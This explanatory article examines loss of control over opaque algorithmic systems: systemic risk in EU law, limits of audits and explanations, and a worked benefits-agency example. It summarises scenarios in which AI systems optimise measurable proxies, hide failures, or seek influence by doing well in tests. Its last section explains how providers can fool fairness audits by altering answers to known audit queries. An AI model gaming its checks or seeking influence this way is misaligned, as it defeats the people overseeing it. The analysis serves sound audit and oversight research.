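# Loss of control over algorithmic information systems: dependence, systemic risk and the limits of audits and explanations

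## Background: control, systemic risk and opacity

Algorithmic information systems are computer programs that rank information, score people or advise decision-makers. They include search engines, credit scores and chatbots that officials ask for advice. They also include recommender systems, which select and order the posts, videos or products each user of a platform sees. Institutions and the public increasingly rely on these systems, but most cannot fully check them, and often neither can the firms and agencies that run them. Loss of control over these systems means that the people who depend on them become less able to set and reach their own goals. It is an open question how far this reliance is dangerous in itself, apart from the harm done by particular wrong outputs, and how much audits, explanations and monitoring can reveal about it. Much of the vocabulary for discussing these problems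 comes from the older fields of cybernetics (the study of feedback and regulation in machines and organisations) and the economics of banking.

### Control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as an entity's ability to set goals it could plausibly attain and then reach them reliably. The entity may be a person, a company, a state or a group as loose as a research community, and its system is whatever it uses to reach the goal. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and buying a lottery ticket doesn't give someone control of the draw, because luck is not a reliable method. The definition starts from the people who set the goals, whereas much writing on AI uses "loss of control" only for events in which people can no longer constrain what an AI system does.

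An entity needs four things to be in control. It must be able to set goals and change them when they fail or stop making sense. Its system needs a working control loop, which senses the relevant part of the world, decides what to do, intervenes, and then senses again to find out what the intervention changed. The system also needs enough capacity to cope with disturbances, a requirement that the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated in 1956 as the law of requisite variety. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard lacks this capacity, and so does a powerful one whose thermostat reads the temperature once a year. Finally, if parts of the system have their own goals, pursuing those goals must help achieve the overall goal.

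A public agency might pay housing benefit to 200,000 households and use a model to score each new claim from 0 to 100 for the likelihood of error or fraud. The agency's goal is to pay the right amount to everyone entitled to it within four weeks. It gets its information from claim forms, payroll records and, later, the outcomes of investigations and appeals. It decides by score, with a caseworker looking into any claim above 80 and the software approving the rest. It intervenes by paying, withholding payment or asking the claimant for papers. Appeals provide feedback, because a run of successful appeals against high scores is a sign that something is wrong with the scores.

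Any of this can fail while the software runs as its makers intended. If appeals take two years, the agency learns of its errors two years late. If a recession doubles the number of claims, it may have too few caseworkers. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, so caseworkers who are allowed to overrule the score but never do so add nothing to the agency's effective capacity. Sub-goals can diverge from the main goal, for instance if managers in the fraud unit earn bonuses for money recovered while the agency's purpose is correct payment. And if the eligibility rules remain only in a supplier's model, the agency may be unable to change its goals when parliament changes the law.

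In cybernetics, Roger Conant and Ashby argued in 1970 that a good regulator needs a good model of what it regulates. Chin and colleagues apply this to whoever makes the decisions in a control loop. An agency that does not know what affects its score will have trouble predicting the effect of moving the threshold from 80 to 70.

Control in this sense comes in degrees and is relative to a particular entity and goal. Chin and colleagues write it as a function *f*(*g*, *s*), which returns "yes" if the goal *g* is plausible and the system *s* would reliably reach it. An entity is in control of *g* if it has available some *s* for which *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes. The agency can therefore be in control of paying within four weeks but not of paying correctly. It does not have to direct every detail, just as a shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing each sheep. Loss of control is the weakening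 or end of this ability for a given person, institution or society. This can happen without any AI gaining control, and the scoring model in the example does not gain it.

### Systemic risk

If the agency starts paying the wrong amounts, the harm may be limited to its claimants. Economists use the term systemic risk for harm that spreads further. Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk*, define it as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system", as opposed to individual parts. The evidence for it is correlation among the parts, such as banks failing in clusters instead of one at a time.

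Kaufman and Scott found three versions of the idea in the banking literature:

- **A big shock.** One event damages most of the economy at nearly the same time. How the damage reaches each bank usually stays unspecified.
- **A chain reaction.** Bank A cannot repay Bank B, the loss exceeds B's capital (the cushion that absorbs losses), B defaults on Bank C, and so on down a row of dominoes.
- **A common shock.** Banks that owe each other nothing hold similar investments. When one fails, investors examine the others for the same weakness and withdraw their money. No domino falls on another, but the fall of one makes people inspect those standing nearby.

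Kaufman and Scott judged the chain reaction to be rarer than the common shock. When Continental Illinois, then the seventh biggest bank in the United States, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits or loans with it. Congressional staff calculated that even a loss of 60 cents on the dollar, more than ten times the loss at the time, would have made only 27 of those banks insolvent. Trouble at one American bank did spread to others, but almost exclusively to banks with similar holdings. Kaufman and Scott wrote before the crisis of 2008, so their work doesn't settle the question for banking. After that crisis, the European Union defined systemic risk in its financial law as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) trace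 the term from there into digital regulation and propose their own four criteria for AI and platforms.

EU legislators have since used the term in two laws on digital technology, with a different meaning in each. Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, obliges the providers of very large platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services, algorithms included. The duty applies from 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. Providers repeat the assessment at least once a year and undergo a yearly independent audit. The DSA contains no definition of systemic risk. It has a list of four kinds instead:

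- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, among them privacy, freedom of expression and non-discrimination;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

Under a rule of thumb in *Explaining systemic risk* (Rijo, 2026), a single illegal post is a matter for moderators, while systemic risk concerns whether the recommender system, the advertising auction and the interface design combine to spread such posts at scale.

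The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, defines systemic risk in point 65 of the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. These capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced such models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, for example from a model's developer to the firms that build products on it. Hacker and colleagues explain that the law presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, a computer's elementary calculations.

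The benefits agency's scoring model would fall outside this definition even if every agency in Europe bought the same one, because a model that can only score claims is not a general-purpose model. Kaufman and Scott's definition is not limited to general-purpose models.

For the models that fall under it, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice from 2025, describes one way for providers to comply. Signatories must always examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. They must also look for other systemic risks. Loss of control here means that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Chin and colleagues use the phrase much more broadly. The agency could switch off its scoring model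 and so be in control by the Code's standard, but it would still have no way to pay claims correctly.

### Opacity

The Code also lists a lack of explainability or transparency among the possible sources of systemic risk. A system is opaque when the people who must judge it cannot find out why it produces its outputs. Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in 2016, which John Danaher set out with examples in *What's happening inside the black box* (2016).

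Secrecy is the simplest kind of opacity. Google does not publish the details of how it ranks pages, partly because competitors would copy them and partly because website owners would use them to push their own pages up. Governments that rank citizens by likelihood of tax fraud also have reason to keep their methods secret, since people could use the details to avoid detection. People create this kind of opacity, so they can also remove it by changing secrecy laws or, less drastically, by appointing auditors to examine the system on the public's behalf.

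Even if every operator published its code, most people would lack the technical skill to read it. Danaher suggests addressing this through education, public outreach by computer scientists, and specialist journalists who explain code in plain language.

The complexity of learned models is harder to deal with. A machine-learning model acquires its rules by adjusting itself to examples, sometimes billions of them with thousands of properties each, rather than from programmers. It may work well even though no one can state the rules it follows. Ordinary software is also opaque, though less so, when large teams assemble it from older pieces. Neither a new law nor a better school curriculum removes this opacity, and the only way around it that Danaher saw was to redesign the system so that it does not depend on such models.

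The same system can be opaque to different people for different reasons. A benefits agency may refuse to tell a claimant how it calculated their score. A caseworker may be allowed to read the documentation but lack the training to understand it. The agency's data scientists have both access and training, but may still be unable to explain why one claim scored 83 and a nearly identical one scored 41.

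### Audits, explanations and monitoring

Institutions have three main ways to find out about a system they cannot simply read, and each answers a different question.

In an audit, someone other than the operator examines a system and concludes whether it meets a stated criterion. New York City, for example, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. An auditor of the benefits agency might check whether the score flags correct claims from single parents more often than correct claims from couples. The conclusion holds for the version of the model the auditor examined and the criterion the auditor used. It also depends on the auditor's independence. For outside evaluators, the Code of Practice defines independence as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider and being free from the provider's control in reaching conclusions.

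An explanation gives the reason a system produced a particular output. The agency might tell a claimant that the model gave a high score because the income on the form did not match the payroll record. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that influenced the output. If the model actually based the score on the claimant's postcode, the explanation is unfaithful, even if it sounds sensible and the incomes do differ. The US standards institute NIST has a similar requirement, which it calls explanation accuracy. Some explanations come from a separate method that analyses the model, and others come from the model itself. Language models often write out a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, while working towards an answer. Researchers have to test whether such a trace is also a faithful explanation.

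Monitoring is meant to continuously track a system in use and detect kinds of behaviour that someone has specified in advance. The agency could count flagged claims by district every week and set an alarm for any sudden jump, but that alarm would miss a fault that raised scores evenly everywhere. The AI Act calls the provider's side of this work "post-market monitoring", which means collecting and reviewing experience from a system's use to spot any need for immediate correction. *Managing New Technology* (Toye Scott, Stiles and Debata, 2022), a review of how organisations manage the risks of their models, treats monitoring, recalibration and repeated audits as work that lasts as long as the model is in use.

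What an auditor can find out depends heavily on access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels:

| Level of access | What the auditor gets | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can send inputs and see outputs | Running test sets; searching for inputs that cause failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as the probabilities behind an output | Searches that use this information as a guide |
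| White-box | The whole model: its learned numbers (weights), the values it computes on the way to an output (activations), and the ability to train it further | Studying internal mechanisms; bringing out dormant abilities through further training |
| Outside-the-box | Source code, training data, documentation, details of deployment, results of internal tests | Tracing a fault to the data or to a developer's decision |

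"Inside access" is a convenient name for all access beyond black-box access. It includes white-box and outside-the-box access, and an auditor can have either without the other. For example, an auditor may have all of a model's weights but never see its training data.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues do not dispute that such access is useful, but they object that it leaves too much out. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all, the choice of test inputs biases the result, and the auditor cannot examine the model separately from any filters around it.

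At the benefits agency, a black-box auditor could submit 10,000 pairs of invented claims, identical except for the claimant's nationality, and compare the scores. A consistent gap would show that nationality affects the score. Even if there were no gap, the model might still treat foreign claimants worse through a detail correlated with nationality, such as the type of rental contract. The test would miss this because the auditor had kept that detail the same within each pair. An auditor with inside access could look for it in the training data, and might also discover that past investigators had drawn most of their cases from two districts.

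## The argument that reliance on opaque systems is a systemic risk of its own

If an auditor discovers that past investigators drew most of their cases from two districts, the benefits agency can correct its model and let caseworkers decide claims by hand in the meantime. The argument that reliance is a systemic risk of its own concerns institutions that can do neither, because nobody finds the fault and too few people are left to do the work by hand. Its parts come from writing on AI safety, regulation and medical ethics. Put together, they make five premises and a conclusion:

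1. Institutions rely on systems that neither they nor outsiders can fully check.
2. Audits, explanations and monitoring miss some of the important faults in these systems.
3. Reliance turns into dependence, meaning that the institution can no longer check, replace or switch off the system at a bearable cost.
4. An institution that misses faults and cannot do without the system loses the ability to notice and correct departures from its own goals.
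5. Many connected institutions use the same or similar systems, so they make the same errors at the same time. This is shared failure.
6. Reliance can therefore stop a whole system of institutions from working properly, even while most outputs are correct.

### A system that is right 99% of the time

Suppose the benefits agency receives 100,000 new claims a year, and 1,000 of them are wrong. Its model flags 1,000 claims for investigation, and 500 of those are wrong. The model therefore misses 500 wrong claims and flags 500 correct ones. That makes 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 decisions, or 99% accuracy. The high scores are also accurate, because a high score means that a claim resembles past claims that investigators rejected, and the flagged claims do resemble them.

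The supplier installs an update. The 500 mistaken flags used to be spread across all sorts of claimants, but now nearly all fall on self-employed people, whose income varies from month to month. The number of flags, the share that turn out to be justified and the overall accuracy stay the same. The agency monitors these three figures without breaking them down by occupation, so it does not notice the change.

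Even if someone told the agency, it could not stop using the model, because the 20 caseworkers it has kept can each decide ten claims a day by hand. In four weeks they would decide 4,000 claims, while about 7,700 new ones arrived.

The agency cannot tell when the model has changed, and could not act on the change if it did know. It had this problem before the update, and would still have it if the update had been harmless. The problem differs from error, which concerns single outputs, because the agency has no more errors after the update than before. It also differs from misinformation, which concerns false or misleading content, because the model produces none.

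Misinformation can also be a systemic risk. Jalli (2025) argues in *Reframing misinformation as informational-systemic risk in the age of societal volatility* that degraded information can set off failures that spread from one part of society to another. Online rumours helped speed up the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. During Hurricanes Harvey and Irma, false rumours about identity checks at shelters discouraged vulnerable people from seeking safety. Jalli blames the design of platforms more than individual falsehoods, and proposes that platforms simulate how false stories would spread through their recommender systems, much as banks run stress tests. Such a test could show a platform where it amplifies rumours, but it would not help the benefits agency, because the agency's system does not spread rumours.

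### How well the premises hold

People can check many systems without understanding how they work. A weather service can compare yesterday's forecast with today's weather even if its model is opaque. Opacity therefore leads people to miss faults mainly when outcomes are a poor guide, because they arrive late or never, or because the system influences which outcomes people see. The benefits agency has the last of these problems because it investigates only high-scoring claims. Unless it also checks a random sample of the others, it will rarely learn which of them were wrong.

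Reliance also does not have to become dependence. The agency could have caseworkers decide one claim in twenty without seeing the score, which would keep them in practice and give the agency independent decisions to compare with the model's output. But that costs money every year, and it looks like waste when the model works well. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, draws a similar distinction for individuals. Deferring to an AI is not disempowering in itself, but becomes so if it leads people to a distorted picture of reality, to value judgements that are not really theirs, or to actions that don't fit their values.

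People lose control of a system only if they depend on it and miss its faults. A hospital cannot run for long without electricity, but everyone in the building knows when the power fails. Someone watching films on a streaming service may not know why it suggests a particular one, but can easily choose another.

Institutions that share a model are more likely to fail at the same time. In a simple example, each of ten agencies has a 5% chance in any year that its model develops a serious fault that nobody notices. If they use separate models and the faults are independent, the chance that all ten have one in the same year is 0.05<sup>10</sup>, or about one in ten trillion. If all ten use the same model, the chance is 5%. Both arrangements average half a faulty agency a year, so a count of errors over many years would not reveal the difference. With separate models, however, comparing one faulty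 agency with the nine healthy ones could expose the fault, and the nine might take over some of its work. Real cases lie between these extremes, since models from different suppliers may have learned from similar data.

A shared failure may be trivial. If ten agencies all misspell the same street name, no system has broken down. The conclusion needs a standard for when a failure is serious enough to count as systemic.

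### Criteria and levels

Hacker and colleagues propose four criteria for systemic risk from AI and platforms, which they derived from definitions in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems:

- **Scale.** The expected damage affects a large part of a system.
- **Collective harm.** The damage is more than the sum of what individuals suffer, for instance because an institution stops fulfilling its function.
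- **Irreversibility.** The damage may be impossible to undo.
- **Complexity.** The parts are so interconnected that a failure can cascade in ways nobody can fully predict.

Hacker and colleagues apply these criteria to hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce. ChatGPT seriously harmed a Norwegian man by wrongly linking him to child murder, but they would not call that harm systemic if such cases remained exceptional. It would be systemic if plausible falsehoods became so common that people lost trust in sources of information generally, including evidence in court. They treat discrimination the same way. Bias that wrongs one person in a single decision can, across millions of decisions, shut a group out of jobs, housing and credit, and correcting the model later doesn't give people back what they lost.

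They also distinguish four levels at which systemic risk can arise:

| Level | How the failure arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many organisations build on one model or platform | A biased language model affects hiring, lending and content moderation together |
| Several models | Different models fail in the same way because they have similar data or designs | Financial firms' models all react alike and make a market panic worse |
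| Model and platform | A large platform spreads or amplifies what a model produces | The chatbot Grok produced sexual images of people without their consent, at scale, on X |
| Model and institution | A model becomes part of policing, finance or government | Predictive policing sends patrols according to past biases and entrenches them |

A model can belong to more than one level. The benefits agency's model is part of an institution, and if every agency in the country bought it, it would also be a single model on which many organisations depend. Using levels has an advantage over the AI Act's definition, which leaves such a model out. Hacker and colleagues object that a small system deep inside critical infrastructure may matter more than a large one that few people use.

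The criteria have no thresholds, though, so two people could agree on all the facts about the agency and still disagree about whether the risk is systemic. They also mainly measure harm, but an institution may lose the ability to correct a system long before the system harms anyone. Irreversibility is the criterion that comes closest to covering this loss, because people cannot reverse damage they have not noticed.

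### Versions that end in catastrophe

Some authors take this line of reasoning much further, to a point where humanity as a whole loses control of its future.

*What failure looks like*, an influential online essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), starts by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Trial and error can find ways to lower the number of reported crimes, but it is much worse at finding ways to prevent crime, because it is hard to tell which attempts have worked. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between how well we can pursue the two kinds of goal. A police force that uses machine learning to improve its figures may eventually do so by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints.

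At first people notice problems and choose better measures. Eventually these repairs become too complicated for them, so they automate the repairs too, again with measurable targets. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will get richer for a while. States that slow down will fall behind economically and militarily.

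Institutions might also miss faults because their systems learn to improve the same signals that the institutions use to check them. This argument assumes that human reasoning cannot keep up with machine learning on hard-to-measure goals, and that developers fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of making AI systems try to do what their operators want.

The essay has a second, more violent ending. Training may happen to produce systems that seek influence, and these would do well in tests because good results help them gain it. In what Christiano calls a correlated automation failure, a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack then causes a few automated systems to fail. This creates conditions that other systems were not trained for, so those fail too, and people have become too dependent on automation to recover. Such a cascade could also happen among systems that do not seek influence,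 but in Christiano's version the people who survive face powerful systems that they probably cannot get rid of. Christiano finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would emerge by default, but does not know how often.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises a scenario, published by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in 2025, in which society collapses without any single large failure. Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" risk, in which an AI system abruptly causes a catastrophe, with risk that accumulates from less severe harms. These include manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and declining trust, economic instability, and violations of rights. Each harm makes society less able to withstand the others, until the combination leads to an irreversible collapse.

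In Kasirzadeh's scenario, different kinds of harm also interact, so auditors checking one system for one fault could find nothing alarming even as the overall danger grew. The scenario depends on the assumption that harms build up faster than societies repair them.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask why economies, states and cultures serve people's interests at all. Part of their answer is that people influence them openly, by voting or choosing what to buy. The other part is that these systems need people. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes, and on officials and soldiers to carry out its orders, cannot ignore them entirely. The rest of the argument follows in steps:

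- As AI replaces human work and thought, institutions need people less, and both kinds of influence weaken.
- Where institutions already gain from outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those gains more effectively.
- Problems in one area make others worse, as when companies use economic power to change the law in their favour.
- In the end, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way.

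Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have less and less influence compared with AI systems, from absolute disempowerment, in which they may struggle to secure even basic necessities.

Kulveit and colleagues worry that institutions may stop needing people, which is a different risk from the benefits agency's dependence on its model. Their argument assumes that AI becomes good enough to replace people in most important roles, and that institutions' need for people has so far done much to protect people's interests. *Who's in Charge?* describes one way this could begin. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone because they are faster or more capable, even though their decisions fit human values less well.

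Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios hardly anyone resists as society moves towards disaster, although people have often resisted new technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely.

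This is a good reason to doubt that the scenarios would unfold as written. It is less reassuring about faults that nobody can see. Workers know when they lose their jobs, but self-employed claimants may not know that an update has made the agency suspicious of them. Jedlička points out that people act on their interpretation of a situation, right or wrong, so resistance could arise anyway. But people who don't know where a fault lies may well demand the wrong remedy. Christiano's essay describes populist campaigns for reform that fail for much the same reason.

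The catastrophic versions of this argument need more premises than the basic one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that every step from a first failure to a permanent loss needs its own evidence. Handing decisions to AI does not permanently disempower people if they keep the right to decide, have alternatives and can revise the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only when they have no realistic way to reverse it. Evidence that an agency cannot replace its model would support one of these steps, and the basic argument could be right even if a later step did not follow.

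### Objections

**We safely rely on many things we cannot explain.** The philosopher Alex John London made this argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium to stabilise mood although nobody can fully explain its effect. They trust these drugs because of the results. But surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a plausible theory about how breast cancer returns, until clinical trials showed it was false. London concluded that careful testing matters more than explanation, and that a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models could lead to deaths.

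Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, replies that the comparison with lithium fails. Doctors know which facts about the patient and the drug's trials count in favour of prescribing lithium, but they may not know which facts about the patient an opaque model relied on. Chan would still allow doctors to use such a model when the patient has little to lose, or as a "co-pilot" whose suggestions they can confirm independently. Using it as a co-pilot only works as long as doctors keep the skill to confirm its suggestions.

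*"Just" accuracy?* (2022) argues that London's standard of accuracy is not enough when a system decides who gets scarce medical resources, because a fair procedure also requires an explanation. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) argues that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't, which gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reviewed 34 publications and found neither a consensus on this dispute nor a trend over time.

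London is right that opacity alone is not the danger, and the argument should not rest on it. But the drug comparison leaves out two features of the benefits agency's situation. Its supplier can change the model overnight, after which the old test results may no longer apply, while lithium is still the substance that researchers tested. The agency may also be unable to stop using the model, as a doctor can take a patient off lithium and try something else. If regular testing catches important changes and institutions can still switch to an alternative, London's view holds for algorithmic systems too.

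**Human officials are opaque too.** An experienced caseworker may be unable to say why a claim looks suspicious, and may invent a reason when asked. London makes a similar point about doctors, whose judgement often rests on associations that nobody else can inspect. A model is in some ways easier to examine. An auditor can run the same 10,000 claims through it twice, which would be impractical with a caseworker, and developers can measure its accuracy and improve it step by step.

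The comparison between officials and models is weaker for shared failure. Caseworkers have different histories and don't all change their habits at once. If one is unusually hard on self-employed claimants, the contrast with other caseworkers' decisions can reveal it. But officials share training, guidelines and prejudices, so their errors are not independent either. The relevant comparison is between how often officials go wrong together and how often models do.

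Hacker and colleagues report several criticisms that "systemic risk" is too vague to test. One is that the term's use in EU law leaves room for political pressure and for negotiation with the companies concerned. Another is that deciding which broad social harms to reduce involves value judgements. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario add that computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists can all model a systemic risk in legitimate but incompatible ways, with no principled way to choose between them.

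The four criteria reduce this vagueness but can't remove it without thresholds. It is more useful to break the argument into separately testable claims about faults, people and institutions. Researchers can find out how many planted faults an auditor catches, for example, without agreeing on what "systemic" means.

Control comes in degrees, so an agency that never had full control can still lose some of what it had. Chin and colleagues cite an objection from the debate about AI that society never had such control to lose. For example, before it had a model, the benefits agency lost files, applied rules inconsistently and took months to discover its mistakes. They agree that people could lose control in their sense long before modern AI.

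The objection does make the argument harder to prove, because an agency that understands its model poorly may have understood its old procedures no better. The evidence has to show a decline, compared with the same institution earlier or with a similar one that works without the system. Such a decline is not always bad. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, points out that control over other people is often wrong. If an agency became less able to carry out an unjust policy, its claimants might be better off.

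### Three claims to test

The general case for the argument now depends on three claims of fact.

**Claim A is that audits, explanations and monitoring miss important faults.** A fault is important if knowing about it would lead the institution to change the system or stop using it. To test the claim, researchers need to know about the faults independently of these methods, either because they planted them or because the faults came to light in some other way. The claim would be false if the methods found nearly all such faults with the access that auditors usually get.

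**Claim B is that people lose the ability to check or replace the system.** Evidence for it has to show that people could do this before and have become worse at it. The claim would be weaker if people who had long relied on a system could still catch its errors and do the work without it about as well as before.

**Claim C is that failures are shared across institutions.** For this to hold, the systems' errors must coincide more often than their individual error rates would produce by chance. Otherwise, institutions with different systems could expose one another's faults and take over some of one another's work. Claims A and B would then describe a loss of control in individual institutions, but not a systemic risk.

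## Mathematical results on what an outside audit can prove

Claim A, that audits, explanations and monitoring miss important faults, is partly supported by arithmetic. An auditor with black-box access sees a limited number of answers from a system that will give many more, and can calculate in advance how much those answers can prove. The calculation is simplest when the operator is honest and the system is just too large to test completely. It changes when the operator knows about the audit and can adjust the system's answers.

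### What a clean test proves

Suppose an auditor tests *n* cases drawn at random and finds no fault. If the system's true fault rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest fault rate still plausible, the auditor sets this probability to 5% and solves for *p*. The exact answer is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives for small clinical trials. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is close to 3/*n* for all but the smallest samples.

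*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons when many were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct may still have a true injury rate of 3%. The rule's 95% confidence means that a surgeon with a higher rate would have had such a record less than one time in twenty.

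The same rule applies to algorithms. This is what it allows for a system that makes 10 million decisions a day:

| Tests without a fault | Highest fault rate still plausible | Faults a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 57,000 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 14,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this reasoning to eight sets of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful answers from language models. The largest has 2,100 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts would have a 73% chance of giving none on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts. Testers would need about 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5%. For a model that fails once in 100 attempts, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight sets have at least that many. A clean test is therefore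 good evidence against common faults but weak evidence against rare ones, which still matter in a system with millions of users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that people often use a model orders of magnitude more than its testers did, and proposes using a smaller number of queries to forecast failures at full scale.

The bound also applies only to cases like those in the test. If self-employed people make 5% of the claims at the benefits agency, a random sample of 3,000 claims will include about 150 of theirs. If the auditor finds no faults, the upper bound on the fault rate is 0.1% for all claims but 3/150, or 2%, for the self-employed. To get the 0.1% bound for them, the auditor has to test 3,000 of their claims. The auditor also has to start the count again when the supplier installs an update. And the auditor must be able to recognise a fault, which is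 difficult when a wrongly flagged claim looks like a rightly flagged one until someone investigates.

Some faults appear only under a particular condition. For example, the agency's model might go wrong only for people who became self-employed in the month they moved house. If one test case in 10,000 fits this description, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 random tests include no such case. If a recession later makes these claimants 200 times as common, the fault rate rises from 0.01% to 2%, and an auditor whose tests included no such case would have had no warning. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves more generally that no black-box method can reliably estimate the risk in real use if the tests are expected to meet the triggering condition only a handful of times or less. Choosing each test based on earlier answers does not help an auditor who has no idea what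 the condition is. For assurance against the worst case, the auditor needs something besides black-box tests, such as monitoring in use or a study of the model's internal workings.

### Changing the answers during an audit

Regulators usually announce their audits, so a provider often knows which questions come from them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of Meta, which ran the same searches of its advertising library as Japanese regulators, before they did, and deleted the fraudulent advertisements it found. The paper then calculates how many answers a provider would have to change to pass a fairness audit.

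Their audit measures the demographic parity gap, *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>, where *p*<sub>1</sub> is the share of one group that receives a favourable decision and *p*<sub>0</sub> is the share of the other. The provider passes if the gap, in either direction, is no larger than a threshold set by the auditor. The measure does not depend on whether the decisions are correct. It is popular with researchers because it can be calculated from the system's answers alone, which also makes it easy to manipulate.

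Suppose the auditor of the benefits agency submits 200 claims from employees and 200 from self-employed people. The model approves 180 (90%) of the employees' claims and 156 (78%) of the self-employed people's claims without investigation, a gap of 12 percentage points. If the threshold is 2 points, the supplier has to reduce the measured gap by 10 points to pass.

Changing one answer in a group of 200 moves that group's share by 1/200, or half a percentage point. The supplier therefore has to change at least 20 answers, for example by approving 20 more self-employed claimants. If the smaller group has *n* members, one changed answer can move the gap by at most 1/*n*, so hiding an excess of *d* above the threshold takes at least *d* × *n* changed answers, rounded up. With 400 queries split equally and *d* = 0.01, that is two answers. Fewer changes can be enough when the groups are unequal.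 If only 40 of the 400 claims came from self-employed people, four changed answers could hide the 10 points.

The two-answer case is less alarming than it sounds, because even an honest audit of this size could not establish a 1-point excess. With 200 claims in each group and approval rates like these, chance alone typically shifts the measured gap by three or four points. The 20-answer case is more troubling, because an honest audit would probably have detected a 12-point gap.

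An auditor can fight back with check questions, to which it already knows the system's real answers, perhaps because it has obtained them earlier as an ordinary user. A changed answer to any of these exposes the provider. Godinot and colleagues give the probability of detection as

1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup>

where *n* is the number of queries, *m* the number of changed answers, *k* the number of check questions and *q* the probability that the provider fails to recognise a check question as such. With 400 queries, 20 check questions and *q* = 1, the auditor has about a 10% chance of catching a provider that changes two answers, and about a 64% chance if it changes twenty. If the provider can recognise half of the check questions, the second figure falls to about 40%.

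For a given number of check questions, the chance of detection in this formula depends on the share of answers that the provider changes. If the whole audit were ten times larger, the provider would have to change ten times as many answers, but the share would stay the same, and so would the chance of detection with 20 check questions. The auditor would measure the gap more precisely but would be no better at detecting deception. To improve detection, the auditor needs more check questions, each of which requires a reliable answer from a source other than the official audit.

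### One source or two

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, consider a platform that answers the auditor through one interface and its users through another. The platform can use a fair model for the auditor and an unfair one for users. They show in Lemma 1 that an auditor who sees only the auditor's interface cannot detect any manipulation that brings the answers within the fairness threshold.

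The proof has two cases. If no set of answers to the auditor's questions would pass, the audit fails every platform, honest or not, and is useless. If some set would pass, the platform can give those answers, and the auditor then has the same evidence it would have from a fair platform. Asking more questions through the same interface does not help, because the platform controls those answers too. A failed audit is still informative, since a platform has little reason to make itself look worse than it is. A pass is evidence only about the answers given through the interface, which may not come from the system people use.

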